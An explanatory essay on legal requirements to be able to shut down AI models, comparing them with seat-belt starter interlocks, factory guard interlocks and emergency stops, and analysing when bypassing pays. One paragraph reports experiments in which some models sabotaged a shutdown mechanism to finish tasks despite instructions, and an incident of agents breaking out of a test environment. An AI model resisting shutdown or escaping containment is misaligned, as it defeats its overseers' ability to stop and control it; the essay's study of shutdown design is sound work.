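# Lessons from mandated safety devices for legal requirements of AI shutdown capability

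## What a shutdown requirement asks for and why it may be bypassed

A shutdown requirement is a legal duty to be able to stop an AI model, even if no one ever orders it stopped. Lawmakers in California and the United States Congress have proposed such duties for developers of the most capable models, but none has become law. Other countries have not gone much further. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, technical standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop provision in only seven. Three of the seven apply to an AI system while it is running: the European Union's AI Act, a South Korean statute and a Vietnamese one.

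Laws requiring stopping devices are much older than AI. In 1893, as Perez recounts, Congress made interstate railroads fit brakes that let the engineer control a train's speed. Later laws required safety devices on cars, factory machines, oil wells and phones, and the people affected often disconnected them, designed around them or left them untested. A bypass is any act that leaves a required safety device in place on paper but not working in practice. Whether a shutdown requirement for AI would also be bypassed depends on what the law requires, who has to comply, and what they gain by not complying.

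### Hosted and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Legal definitions have to be more precise, and they usually set a threshold for the computing used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), for instance, sets it at $100 million of computing. Training is the long computation that produces the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a shutdown requirement for frontier models would apply to few companies.

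Who can switch a model off depends largely on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and users reach it over a network, so the provider can change, restrict or withdraw it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone can download the weights and run them. Websites that distribute the files can take them down, which puts off casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. People also copy and retrain open-weight models, and the results (called "derivatives" in legal drafting) spread in the same way. Bengio and colleagues estimated in the same February 2026 report that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

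### What "off" can mean

Shutting down an AI model can mean at least five different acts, which stop different things, although the phrase "kill switch" suggests a single act with a single result.

Stopping a training run prevents a new model from being created but does not affect finished models. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore treat control over training, inference and post-training (the further training that refines a model) as separate capacities. They argue that if a dangerous model already exists, control has to concentrate on inference, and measures aimed at training matter less.

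When a provider stops inference, the model no longer answers anyone, but the weights stay in storage and the provider can start it again. Cutting off users is a narrower measure that can be applied in degrees. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an off-switch for a hosted model as a set of documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a particular customer, retiring one version of the model or, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) adds limits on what the model may do, such as blocking it from browsing the web or calling other software. It also suggests that a provider could keep a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, who keep access when others lose it.

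Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, offer another place to intervene. When an agent sends an email or moves money, its model only emits a request, and a conventional program that holds the relevant passwords and digital keys carries it out. Perez observes that once those credentials are revoked, the model's requests have no effect.

Finally, someone can cut the power to the hardware. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to data-center controls, including switches that disable chips. They rate controls built into the chips themselves much lower, saying that these lack even working prototypes. Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs that investigators would need afterwards.

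None of these completely stops an agent that is already at work. If the provider halts the model, the agent's program keeps running and may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the agent's owner shuts down the program, the model remains available to every other customer. No stop can recall a message or reverse a payment. Perez counts six places where someone can interrupt a running agent, and control over them is typically divided among the model's provider, the company deploying the agent, a cloud operator, a chip maker or regulator, and the electricity supplier. A duty that binds only the developer therefore covers only some of these places.

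### Specifying, verifying and enforcing the duty

A legislature that wants a shutdown device to work has to specify what the device must do, have someone verify that it does so, and enforce the requirement with consequences for failure. It can do one of these well while neglecting the others.

A shutdown requirement is hard to specify because "off" can mean many things. The federal bill lists stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts and shutting down as separate capabilities. SB 1047, the Californian bill of 2024, used the single term "full shutdown" and, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, left the method to the developer. A law that requires a particular device is easy to check, because an inspector can see whether the device is there, but a useless device may pass. A law that requires a result, such as a halt within a set time, is harder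 to satisfy with a token measure, but somebody has to measure the result.

The specification may also leave unspecified who should use the device. The EU's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar, bringing it to a safe state. Perez objects that the Act does not settle who may order the halt or on what evidence. This gap can matter even with simple machinery. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Nobody had bypassed the stop button, but riders went past him for more than twenty minutes, with the marked button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. A shutdown requirement for AI likewise ensures that the system can be stopped but leaves the decision to stop it to other rules.

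Safety devices are hard to verify because they mostly sit idle. A shutdown procedure that nobody has run could be broken for years without anyone noticing. Engineers call this a latent failure, and they look for it with a proof test, a periodic trial in which the device performs its function. For a hosted model, a full proof test means interrupting the service. That costs money, and *Deployment Corrections* predicts that the cost of withdrawing a model will rise as more customers depend on it. A provider could test on a fraction of its machines instead, but this would give weaker evidence that the whole system would stop.

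Enforcement covers fines, orders to fix the fault, and bans on selling the product or running the service. It depends on verification, because a regulator cannot penalize a defect it has no way to find.

### Makers, operators and end users

Three parties may bypass a required device. The maker, who designs and sells the product, may do so to save on design or improve performance. The operator, who runs the product as part of a business, mostly wants to avoid interruptions. The end user, whom the product serves or restrains, may find the device annoying.

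Makers and end users also differ in how easily a regulator can catch them. There are few enough makers for an inspector to visit them all, but a maker knows the design better than the inspector and can hide a bypass inside it. End users leave more obvious traces, but there may be millions of users to inspect. A law that is strictly enforced against makers can still fail if end users bypass the requirement, and relying on end users to comply may require more inspectors than any state will pay for.

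The developer of a hosted frontier model is often both its maker and its operator. Business customers operate the agents they build on the model, and ordinary users can tamper with little beyond their own accounts. With open weights, however, anyone who downloads the model becomes its operator and can remove or ignore any control that came with it. For hosted services that let customers retrain a model, *Beyond Training* similarly rates the shutdown procedures described above as usable today against misuse by ordinary users, but inadequate against someone who retrains a highly capable model for harmful ends.

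With AI, the model itself may bypass the stop, which has no counterpart in the older cases. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 percent of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those situations were contrived. In a benchmark built from everyday scenarios, this kind of misbehavior appeared at a rate of about 16 percent, among the lowest of the motives tested. But the concern extends beyond experiments, since in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment meant to contain them. Perez concludes that a stop should rely on controls the agent cannot alter, and that training a model to accept shutdown does not provide such a control.

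### When bypass pays

The standard way to think about deliberate violations comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person breaks a rule when the expected benefit of doing so exceeds what the person could get by other means. Let Y be the gain from the offense, f the punishment, p the probability of conviction, and U the value the person places on an outcome. The expected value of offending is then

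p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone who cares only about the average result and not about the risk, U drops out and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. If obeying the rule is worth zero, offending pays whenever Y is larger than pf. In the terms used for safety devices, with G for the gain from bypass, p for the chance of being caught and F for the loss if caught, bypass pays when

G > p × F.

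Suppose a law requires the provider of a hosted model to carry out a full shutdown test every year, and each test costs the provider $3 million in lost business. The provider could skip the test and file a report claiming that it took place. If the fine for this is $40 million and the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the expected loss is $2 million. That is less than the $3 million saved, so the provider gains on average by skipping the test. It would no longer gain if the chance of detection rose above 7.5 percent, which is 3 divided by 40. Doubling either the fine to $80 million or the chance of detection to 10 percent would raise the expected loss to $4 million, which is more than the test costs.

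In theory, then, larger fines can substitute for better inspection, and they are cheaper. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the least costly policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely heavily. But he recognized that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the penalty is extreme, and that offenders who like risk respond more to the odds of conviction than to the size of the sentence. He thought the figures then available on seven serious crimes fit the second pattern, though evidence from crimes such as burglary may not apply to software companies.

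A more recent calculation also shows that when penalties are large, compliance depends mainly on the regulator's ability to detect violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a hypothetical company subject to Indian data-protection law. Compliance costs the company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and the damage to its reputation would cost another billion. If the combined chance that a breach occurs and the authorities detect and punish it is 15 percent, defying the law costs 525 million rupees on average, about five times the cost of complying. Compliance remains cheaper until that chance falls below about 3 percent.

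The bare condition leaves out many factors, of which reputation is the easiest to add. If exposure in the invented case would also cost the provider $30 million in departing customers, the expected loss rises to $3.5 million and the test becomes worth running. But concern for reputation can also discourage a provider from using the shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* lists reputational harm, lost revenue and more reckless competitors among the reasons a developer may hesitate to withdraw a model.

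The expected loss from liability depends on the chance of an accident rather than the chance of an inspection. A one-in-a-thousand annual risk of owing $2 billion in damages because the shutdown failed would add $2 million to the company's expected annual loss. Liability helps only if the victims can sue and the company can pay, and both are doubtful after a catastrophe.

Many people and firms obey laws out of habit, without calculating whether they would gain by breaking them. Becker allowed for this with a separate term for a person's willingness to break the law. Others break rules out of ignorance, and *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes that explaining the law to them may work better than threatening them. It also quotes the legal scholar Julia Black's warning about firms that do calculate: "when compliance becomes a matter of risk management,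 non-compliance becomes an option."

Convenience is the hardest gain to value. Bypassing a device that irritates its user several times a day may gain the user very little financially, but the user notices the benefit constantly. If nobody ever inspects, p is zero and any gain is enough to motivate a bypass, unless the user thinks it is too much trouble.

Six earlier mandates are useful comparisons because in each case the law required a specific device, someone had a reason to defeat it, and the outcome is documented. They covered seat-belt starter interlocks in cars, guards and emergency stops on factory machines, emission controls on vehicles, blowout preventers on offshore oil wells, kill switches in automated share trading, and remote locks for stolen phones.

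## The seat-belt starter interlock of 1974

For a little over a year, almost every new car sold in the United States would not start until the people in its front seats had buckled up. The device was a starter interlock, similar to those that keep factory machines from running while a guard is open. It burdened end users directly, and they got rid of it, first by disconnecting it in their own cars and then by writing to Congress.

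### Why the regulator turned to an interlock

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, intended the interlock to be temporary. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts that the agency wanted cars to have passive restraints, mainly air bags, which protect people without any action on their part. Technical and political obstacles delayed these, so the agency had to work with belts in the meantime. Its crash-protection standard, FMVSS 208, had required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars since January 1968, but few people wore them. In a survey cited in *Buckling Up*, 1 to 6 percent of drivers of 1968 to 1971 models wore both belts, depending on the model year, and 9 to 16 percent wore only the lap belt. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for NHTSA, repeats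 an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the 57,000 traffic deaths in 1972.

NHTSA first tried a reminder light and buzzer, which carmakers had to install from January 1972 if they did not fit passive restraints. The light and buzzer ran for at least a minute if the car was in gear and someone in front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in the belt so it could not retract. The agency expected an interlock to prevent both tricks, and required one on new cars from August 15, 1973.

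NHTSA adopted the interlock requirement after very little testing. The Transportation Research Board found only one earlier trial that NHTSA had paid for, a 1973 study of rental cars by Cohen and Brown. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50 percent in cars with a buzzer and 56 percent in cars with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group with a device said they would disconnect it in their own car. NHTSA therefore had only weak evidence that the interlock would work better than the buzzer, and a clear warning that many drivers might disconnect it.

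### How the interlock worked

According to The Detroit Bureau, a car-industry news site, each front seat had two sensors, one in the seat that registered weight and one in the reel that held the lap belt. A simple logic circuit connected them to the starter. The starter motor would turn only after someone sat down and then either pulled the belt out more than four inches or latched it. A belt that was already fastened when the driver sat down did not count, and the driver had to repeat the sequence at every start. If someone unbuckled during the trip, a buzzer sounded but the engine kept running.

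The circuit could not distinguish a passenger from a heavy bag or a dog on the passenger seat. It also required drivers to buckle up for every start, even to warm the engine or move the car within a driveway.

Faults were common too. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 2,226 drivers of 1974 models by telephone, and 19 percent reported a malfunction. The most frequent complaint, from 9 percent of all drivers, was that the car would not start even with the belt fastened. Only 2 percent reported that the car would start with the belt unfastened, but this figure may be too low, since drivers who always buckled up would never discover that fault. About half of the drivers who reported a malfunction had not had it fixed.

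### How drivers defeated it

A third of the drivers in Westefeld and Phillips' interviews said that someone had disabled the interlock in their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13 percent left the device connected but got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs, hooking it to the door handle or starting the engine without sitting on the seat. Men mostly disabled the interlock themselves, while women more often said that a relative had done it. Mechanics and car dealers also disabled some.

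Drivers may underreport defeating their interlocks when asked by telephone. Berry (1988), in *Experimental Analysis of Specific Auditory-Light Safety Belt Reminder Systems*, reviewed several earlier studies and reported that drivers had defeated 40 to 70 percent of observed interlocks.

The more often people had to deal with the interlock, the more likely they were to disable it. Among drivers covering less than 10,000 miles a year, 28 percent reported a disabled interlock, compared with 43 percent of those covering 20,000 or more. Comfort also mattered for belt use. Westefeld and Phillips scored drivers on five complaints, such as a shoulder belt that rubbed the neck, and found that 72 percent of drivers with no complaints said they usually wore both belts, compared with 7 percent of those with three or more.

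Federal law did not penalize owners who disabled the interlock, because FMVSS 208 regulated only how manufacturers built cars. In March 1974 a congressional office asked NHTSA about a device on sale for defeating the interlock. The agency replied that its authority over a new car ended when the first customer bought it (Schneider 1974, *FMVSS Interpretation*). NHTSA later confirmed in a letter to Senator Thomas Eagleton that it had no regulations on disconnecting safety devices. The federal penalty F in the condition G > p × F was therefore zero, so any gain in convenience was enough to make bypassing the interlock worthwhile. Another 23 percent of drivers told Westefeld and Phillips that they would like to disable the interlock but had not done so. Nearly all of them said they had never got around to it, and only 2 percent mentioned the law.

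### How much belt use rose

Even so, far more people wore belts in cars with the interlock. The best-known evidence comes from Robertson (1975), in *Safety Belt Use in Automobiles with Starter-Interlock and Buzzer-Reminder Systems*. Observers recorded belt use at 138 sites in six areas: Baltimore, Houston, Los Angeles, Richmond, Washington and the New Jersey suburbs of New York. Robertson then compared drivers by the model year of their cars and the device fitted to them. The Transportation Research Board gives the results:

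| Model year and device | Lap and shoulder belt | Lap belt only | Any belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, interlock | 48% | 11% | 59% |
| 1973, buzzer and light | 7% | 21% | 28% |
| 1972, buzzer and light | – | – | 25% |
| 1972, no reminder | – | – | 23% |

The buzzer and light in the 1972 models made almost no difference to belt use. Belt use in the interlock cars was about twice that in the 1973 models, but 41 percent of drivers in the interlock cars were still unbelted. They had disabled the device, fooled it, or buckled up to start the car and then unbuckled.

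The interlock probably did not cause the whole increase. Robertson observed cars already on the road and could not randomly assign devices to drivers. The 1974 models also had a better belt. Its shoulder strap was permanently joined to the lap belt and ran on a reel that let the wearer lean forward. That alone would have led more people to wear both, so the last column of the table is the fairer comparison.

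Belt use in these cars also fell quickly. Westefeld and Phillips collected nearly 30,000 observations of 1974 models in 19 cities. In February 1974, 64 percent of drivers and front passengers were wearing both belts, but by November only 41 percent were. Their follow-up, *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (1976), found 35 percent in June 1975. Over the same period the rate in 1973 models stayed close to 3 percent. Most of the decline came before repeal of the requirement could have had much effect, as drivers learned from experience and from each other how to get around the device.

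By early 1976, the interlock itself may have had little remaining effect on belt use. *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* (Robertson, 1976) reports observations from four metropolitan areas. A third of drivers in 1976 models, which had no interlock, wore a belt, and the figures for 1974 and 1975 models were similar. In older cars, fewer than a quarter of drivers did. This pattern suggests that the improved belts in the newer cars accounted for most of the lasting gain. But a later federal survey found 29.2 percent of drivers belted in 1974 models and 21.1 percent in 1976 models, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, and NHTSA attributed the higher figure to the interlock.

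### The repeal

Most drivers disliked the interlock. In Westefeld and Phillips' interviews, 59 percent viewed it unfavorably and 36 percent favorably. Even among people who usually wore both belts, 41 percent viewed it unfavorably. Many drivers wrote to their representatives. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the "volume and vehemence" of the mail impressed the House, which voted 339 to 49 in 1974 to end the requirement. President Gerald Ford signed the repeal into law on October 27. In *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), he still urged all Americans to wear their belts.

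Congress canceled the rule and restricted future standards. As the ban stood in the U.S. Code (2009), no federal safety standard could require an interlock or accept one as a way of complying. A standard also could not require or accept a belt buzzer that sounded outside the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Cars still had to have belts, and carmakers could still add stronger devices voluntarily.

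NHTSA rewrote FMVSS 208 to comply with the new law. Cars built after February 1975 needed only a warning light and a buzzer lasting four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical basis for that length, and describes a 1976 test with rental cars at Phoenix airport in which the new reminder had no measurable effect. Of the drivers who had it, 13.1 percent wore both belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those with no reminder. When Congress removed the interlock, which people hated, it also stopped NHTSA from requiring longer warnings that might have worked without preventing the car from starting.

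A safety device can work technically and still lose its legal basis if it burdens every user every day. The interlock affected drivers every time they started the car, including those who would have buckled up anyway, but it benefited only the small number who crashed. A shutdown requirement for a hosted AI model would provoke less of this backlash because users would not notice it on an ordinary day, though they would notice false alarms and any test that interrupted the service.

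### Belt laws and better reminders

Belt use eventually rose for other reasons. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the order if states covering two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. The car industry lobbied hard for such laws. New York passed the first in 1984, and by 1992, according to the Transportation Research Board, 42 states and the District of Columbia had one. Observed belt use rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 62 percent in 1992 and 75 percent in 2002. The review *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that belt use reached 85 percent by 2010.

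Belt laws also imposed a daily duty on every driver, so the burden alone cannot explain why the interlock failed. Belt laws were not obviously popular either. In a 1978 national poll, respondents preferred automatic protection by two to one over forcing people to buckle up, whether by interlocks or by fines. But a driver who ignored a belt law could still start the car, and the risk of a ticket depended on the police. By the time most states had passed belt laws, belts were also more comfortable and the public was more convinced of their value.

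Unlike the interlock rule, seat-belt laws gave the person in the seat a reason to comply, and stricter enforcement made a difference. In 2002, belt use averaged 80 percent in places where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69 percent in the other states, nearly all of which allowed a ticket only after a stop for some other offense. Belt use was about 6 percentage points higher in states where fines and court costs came to at least $30 than in states with smaller penalties.

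Carmakers themselves brought back stronger reminders. Ford introduced one on some model-year 2000 vehicles. If the driver was still unbelted after about 65 seconds, a chime and light came on for six seconds and then stopped for thirty, and this cycle repeated for up to five minutes. Because of the eight-second limit, NHTSA had refused a petition to require such systems. Congress lifted that limit in 2012, and the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* now forbids only a standard that requires an interlock.

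Persistent reminders may be as effective as an interlock. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, tested reminders on part-time belt users who had recently received a ticket. Automotive Fleet reports that persistent chimes raised belt use by as much as 34 percent, the same as an interlock that held the car to 15 miles per hour. The institute estimated that fitting persistent reminders to every vehicle could save about 1,500 lives a year. People who never wear belts might react differently.

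### The impaired-driving mandate

Congress has since ordered another device that could stop a person from driving. Section 24220 of the infrastructure law of November 2021 directs NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The system has to work passively, so a sober driver should not have to do anything. Opponents call it a "kill switch", although the section does not give the government or anyone else outside the car a way to turn the car off.

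The law gave NHTSA three years to issue a final rule, and carmakers another two to three years to comply. In November 2023 the House rejected an amendment that would have denied the agency money for the work. A year later the deadline passed without a rule.

The original timetable would have brought the technology into new cars by about 2027, and a claim spread online that cars would get "kill switches" that year. Motor1's *Mechanic Says New 'Kill Switch' Will Allow Government Access To Your Car* covered one widely shared version. In July 2026, Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reported that the claim was wrong. People turned against the interlock after it was in their cars, whereas this mandate met organized opposition before regulators had issued a rule.

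If the technology does arrive, its acceptance will depend heavily on how often it gives false alarms. Suppose a car starts 1,000 times a year and the system wrongly blocks one sober start in 10,000. The average owner would be stranded once a decade, but across 100 million cars there would be 10 million wrongly blocked starts a year.

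## Guards and emergency stops on factory machines

Factory machines have interlocks much like the one in the 1974 cars, and workers disconnect them for similar reasons. But a worker also has an employer, who gains when the machine runs faster and can forbid a bypass, ignore it or ask for it. Germany's accident insurers have studied how often people bypass these devices and why. Their findings led to a method for designers to identify, before a machine is built, which devices people are likely to defeat.

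### How a guard interlock works

A guard is a barrier, such as a door or cover, that keeps people away from moving parts. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the latest edition of the international standard ISO 14119, describes several types of guard interlock. One common type has a shaped metal tongue on the door and a switch on the frame. Closing the door pushes the tongue into the switch, which lets the machine run. Opening the door pulls the tongue out, and the control system stops the machine. If the moving parts take time to stop, a lock can hold the door shut until they do. Closing and locking the door again does not by itself restart the machine.

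The switch detects only the tongue, so a worker can unscrew the tongue from the door or buy a spare, leave it in the switch, and run the machine with the door open.

### Emergency stops and stop categories

An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and presses a button, usually a red one on a yellow background. The button stays down once pressed and mechanically forces electrical contacts apart, even if they have stuck together. The machine runs only while current flows through this circuit, so a broken wire also stops it.

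IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only two of these categories.

| Category | What happens | Example | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | A conveyor coasts to a halt | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then power goes off | A motor slows a heavy spindle before losing power | Yes |
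| 2 | The machine brakes under control and power stays on | A robot arm holds its position between jobs | No |

Cutting the power at once is the simplest way to stop a machine but not always the fastest. A heavy spindle may coast for a long time, whereas its motor could brake it within seconds, so a category 1 stop can be safer as long as the drive still works. A category 2 stop suits a routine pause, but in an emergency it would leave the machine powered, and a control fault could set it moving again.

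ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode. Otherwise a program in mid-cycle, or a colleague pressing "start" at another panel, could cancel it. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, but only permit a restart that someone then has to order separately. This matters because the person who pressed the button may be freeing a trapped hand, out of sight of whoever releases it.

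These distinctions also apply to AI agents. Cutting power to a server resembles a category 0 stop. Letting an agent finish or cancel a half-completed payment before it loses its credentials is closer to category 1. The rule on resetting matters too, because an agent's program might still hold a queue of unfinished instructions and carry them out as soon as the provider restored the model.

An emergency stop does not get in anyone's way until someone presses it, so workers have little reason to disable it. The greater danger is that it fails without anyone noticing. Guards can obstruct work many times a day, and most of the evidence on people deliberately bypassing safety devices concerns guards.

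### How often people defeat them

In Germany, statutory insurers pay for workplace accidents and send inspectors into companies. Their accident statistics did not record whether someone had disabled a safety device, so in 2003 they began a study of metalworking companies. The insurers' federation was then called HVBG and is now part of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues reported the results in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006).

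In the first of the study's two parts, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire. About two-thirds were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other participants in training courses. On average, they estimated that 37 percent of protective devices were permanently or temporarily defeated. The company safety specialists gave a lower figure, just under a third. Respondents also attributed almost a quarter of all workplace accidents to defeated devices.

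Both the 37 percent figure and the accident estimate were made without counting devices or accidents, yet DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) calls the 37 percent figure proven. The accident estimate may be too high. *A survey on bypassing protective devices and guards in Poland* cites Steven Shaw's British analysis of 100 accident reports, which blamed bypassing for 12.4 percent. However, accident reports can miss bypassing if someone reconnected the device before the investigator arrived.

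DGUV's research institute, IFA, repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that respondents estimated safeguards had been defeated on 27.2 percent of machines, permanently on 10 percent and temporarily on 17.2 percent. Most respondents thought the practice had become less common over the previous ten years.

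The drop from 37 to 27 percent is not good evidence of improvement, though, because the earlier survey asked about devices and covered only metalworking, while the later one asked about machines and covered all industries. Among respondents from wood and metal companies, the later estimate was 39.6 percent of machines. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news report on the same survey, puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal.

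### Why they do it

For the second part of the 2006 study, inspectors examined 202 machines on which they had found a defeated device or heard about one from staff. The sample shows what people gained by defeating the devices, but it cannot show how common defeat is, and it probably includes too few changes made in software, which are hard to see.

About a quarter of the operators said the bypass made the work faster and more productive. Others wanted a better view of the tool or workpiece, or an easier way to clear a fault. In more than 9 percent of cases, the bypass was necessary to do the work at all. When IFA later asked which tasks most often led people to defeat safeguards, 63 percent of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52 percent set-up and adjustment, and 51 percent repair. All three often require someone to watch a moving part closely.

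Automatic operation should require little manual work, yet people had defeated safety devices for this mode on 100 of the 202 machines. Apfeld and colleagues found that 60 of these machines had no safe way to do the manual work that remained. The other 40 had a safe way, but it was often inconvenient. For example, the guard restricted the view on five of the eight machining centers in this group and slowed the work on seven of the twelve computer-controlled lathes and milling machines.

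These results suggest that people mostly bypass a device because it obstructs work they have to do. Forbidding the bypass does not give them another way to do that work, so the designer has to remove the obstruction.

Defeating a device also took only about 12 minutes on average, and in three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a special tool. If an operator has to open a door 60 times a shift and each opening takes 20 seconds, the bypass would save 20 minutes a shift, more than the time needed to set it up. The operators also saw little danger, rating the risk from the defeated device at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the inspectors rated it at 4.2.

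A bypass made for one task often remains in place for others. Respondents thought 90 percent of the bypasses could be undone quickly, but 69 percent were still in place during automatic operation. Five percent of operators did not know that they were working on a machine with a bypassed safety device.

Employers often knew that safeguards were being defeated. Almost 60 percent of the companies in the machine survey tolerated the practice, and in 14 percent of cases operators were expected to take part. In the later survey, half of the respondents said that a superior had known of a defeated safeguard. At companies that tolerated the practice, safeguards were defeated on an estimated 33 percent of machines, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere. Of these companies, 36.8 percent had had an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, compared with 17.9 percent of the others. Tolerance may not explain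 the whole difference, since these companies also paid less attention to the problem in training and when buying machines.

Some machine makers helped customers defeat the safety devices. In 19 of the 202 cases, the maker's service or installation staff had shown the customer how, and in ten the maker had supplied the means, such as a key or code. Switch manufacturers privately told the researchers that they sold far more of the matching tongues than switches.

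DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes a vicious circle. A designer overlooks a task such as set-up, a company chooses the machine mainly on price, and its workers defeat the guard so they can use the machine. If no accident follows, the company tolerates the bypass and does not complain to the maker, who sees no reason to change the next model.

### Assessing the incentive in advance

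ISO 14119 addresses this problem at the design stage. It defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock. Its examples of such objects include coins, adhesive tape, wire and spare actuator tongues. A designer therefore cannot dismiss a taped switch as unforeseeable misuse.

A poster by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, describes the standard's procedure. After taking basic precautions, the designer checks whether anyone would have an incentive to defeat the interlock. If so, the designer tries to remove or reduce the incentive by changing the design or adding another operating mode. The designer turns to measures that make defeat harder only if the incentive can't be removed or reduced.

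IFA developed the method for assessing the incentive to defeat a protective device, and the standard adopted it. The assessor takes one device at a time and asks someone familiar with the machine how much of an advantage defeating it would bring in each task. The answer is 0 for none, + for a slight advantage or ++ for a clear one. The incentive is "low" if every entry is 0 and "present" if there is at least one plus. It is "high" if the task is impossible without defeating the device, or if people do the task in an operating mode not meant for it.

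A hypothetical lathe, which spins a metal workpiece against a cutting tool, has one interlocked door and only an automatic mode. In that mode, nothing on the machine moves while the door is open.

| Task | Possible without defeat? | Faster work | Better view | Fewer interruptions | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the workpiece | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Machining a batch | Yes | 0 | ++ | 0 | Present |
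| Clearing metal chips | Yes | + | 0 | ++ | Present |
| Setting up a new job | No | – | – | – | High |

Defeating the interlock gains the operator nothing when changing a workpiece, because the spindle has to stop anyway. It does help during machining, when coolant on the window hides the cut and the cycle stops each time the operator opens the door to clear chips. It also helps when setting up a new job, because the operator has to watch from close by as the tool approaches the workpiece, which this machine does not otherwise allow.

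The door's overall rating is "high" because the method uses the worst result for any task. Averaging the four rows would hide the problem with set-up, and a bypass made for set-up might stay in place all week. According to IFA's *A new app* (2018), a machine with a high incentive for bypassing cannot be considered safe and must not go into service.

The designer could add a set-up mode in which the operator moves the tool from a handheld control while the safety system limits its speed. That would remove the "high" rating. A window that stays clear and a conveyor that carries away chips would address the problems in the two middle rows.

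If workers still have some incentive to bypass the switch, the designer can hide it, use a coded tongue so that an ordinary spare will not work, or attach the tongue with screws that nobody can undo. Switch manufacturers supply such screws, but DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) notes that machine makers usually do not use them. The control system can also check for signs of a bypass. If workers load parts by hand through a door and the machine has finished fifty parts without registering that the door opened, someone has probably defeated the switch.

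Adding an operating mode can create a new risk. European standards for some machine tools now include "process observation", a mode that lets trained staff watch the work with few protective measures in place. DGUV allows it only under narrow conditions, which the company is responsible for enforcing. If operators use this mode for ordinary production, the designer has in effect given them a way to bypass the machine's safeguards.

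The method also relies on one person's judgment and cannot predict whether anyone will act on the incentive. DGUV's surveys did not compare machines that had passed the assessment with others, so they do not show how much the assessment helps. Any effect would take time to appear, since a company may keep a machine for 20 or 30 years.

A provider could assess an AI shutdown control in a similar way. It would list the tasks the control affects, such as updating a model or handling a false alarm, and ask what its staff would gain in each by disabling the control. A control that staff could test only by taking the whole service offline would score badly, like the lathe with no set-up mode.

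### Who is liable

German law places duties on makers, employers and workers. Makers must design guards that people cannot easily bypass. A machine without such guards must not carry the CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that a product meets European requirements. Employers must provide safe machines and restore any safety device that has been bypassed. Workers must use the devices as intended and report defects they cannot fix. The maker may share liability if the safety design was unsuitable and the misuse was foreseeable.

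Tolerating bypassed safety devices can bring severe penalties. After an apprentice died at a glass-grinding machine from which someone had removed a light barrier, a court convicted the company's management of grossly negligent homicide because it had tolerated the bypass. DGUV reports that the sentence included imprisonment and a fine. Others in maintenance and production management also had to pay fines. In civil law, the accident insurer compensates the injured worker but can recover its costs from an employer who acted with gross negligence.

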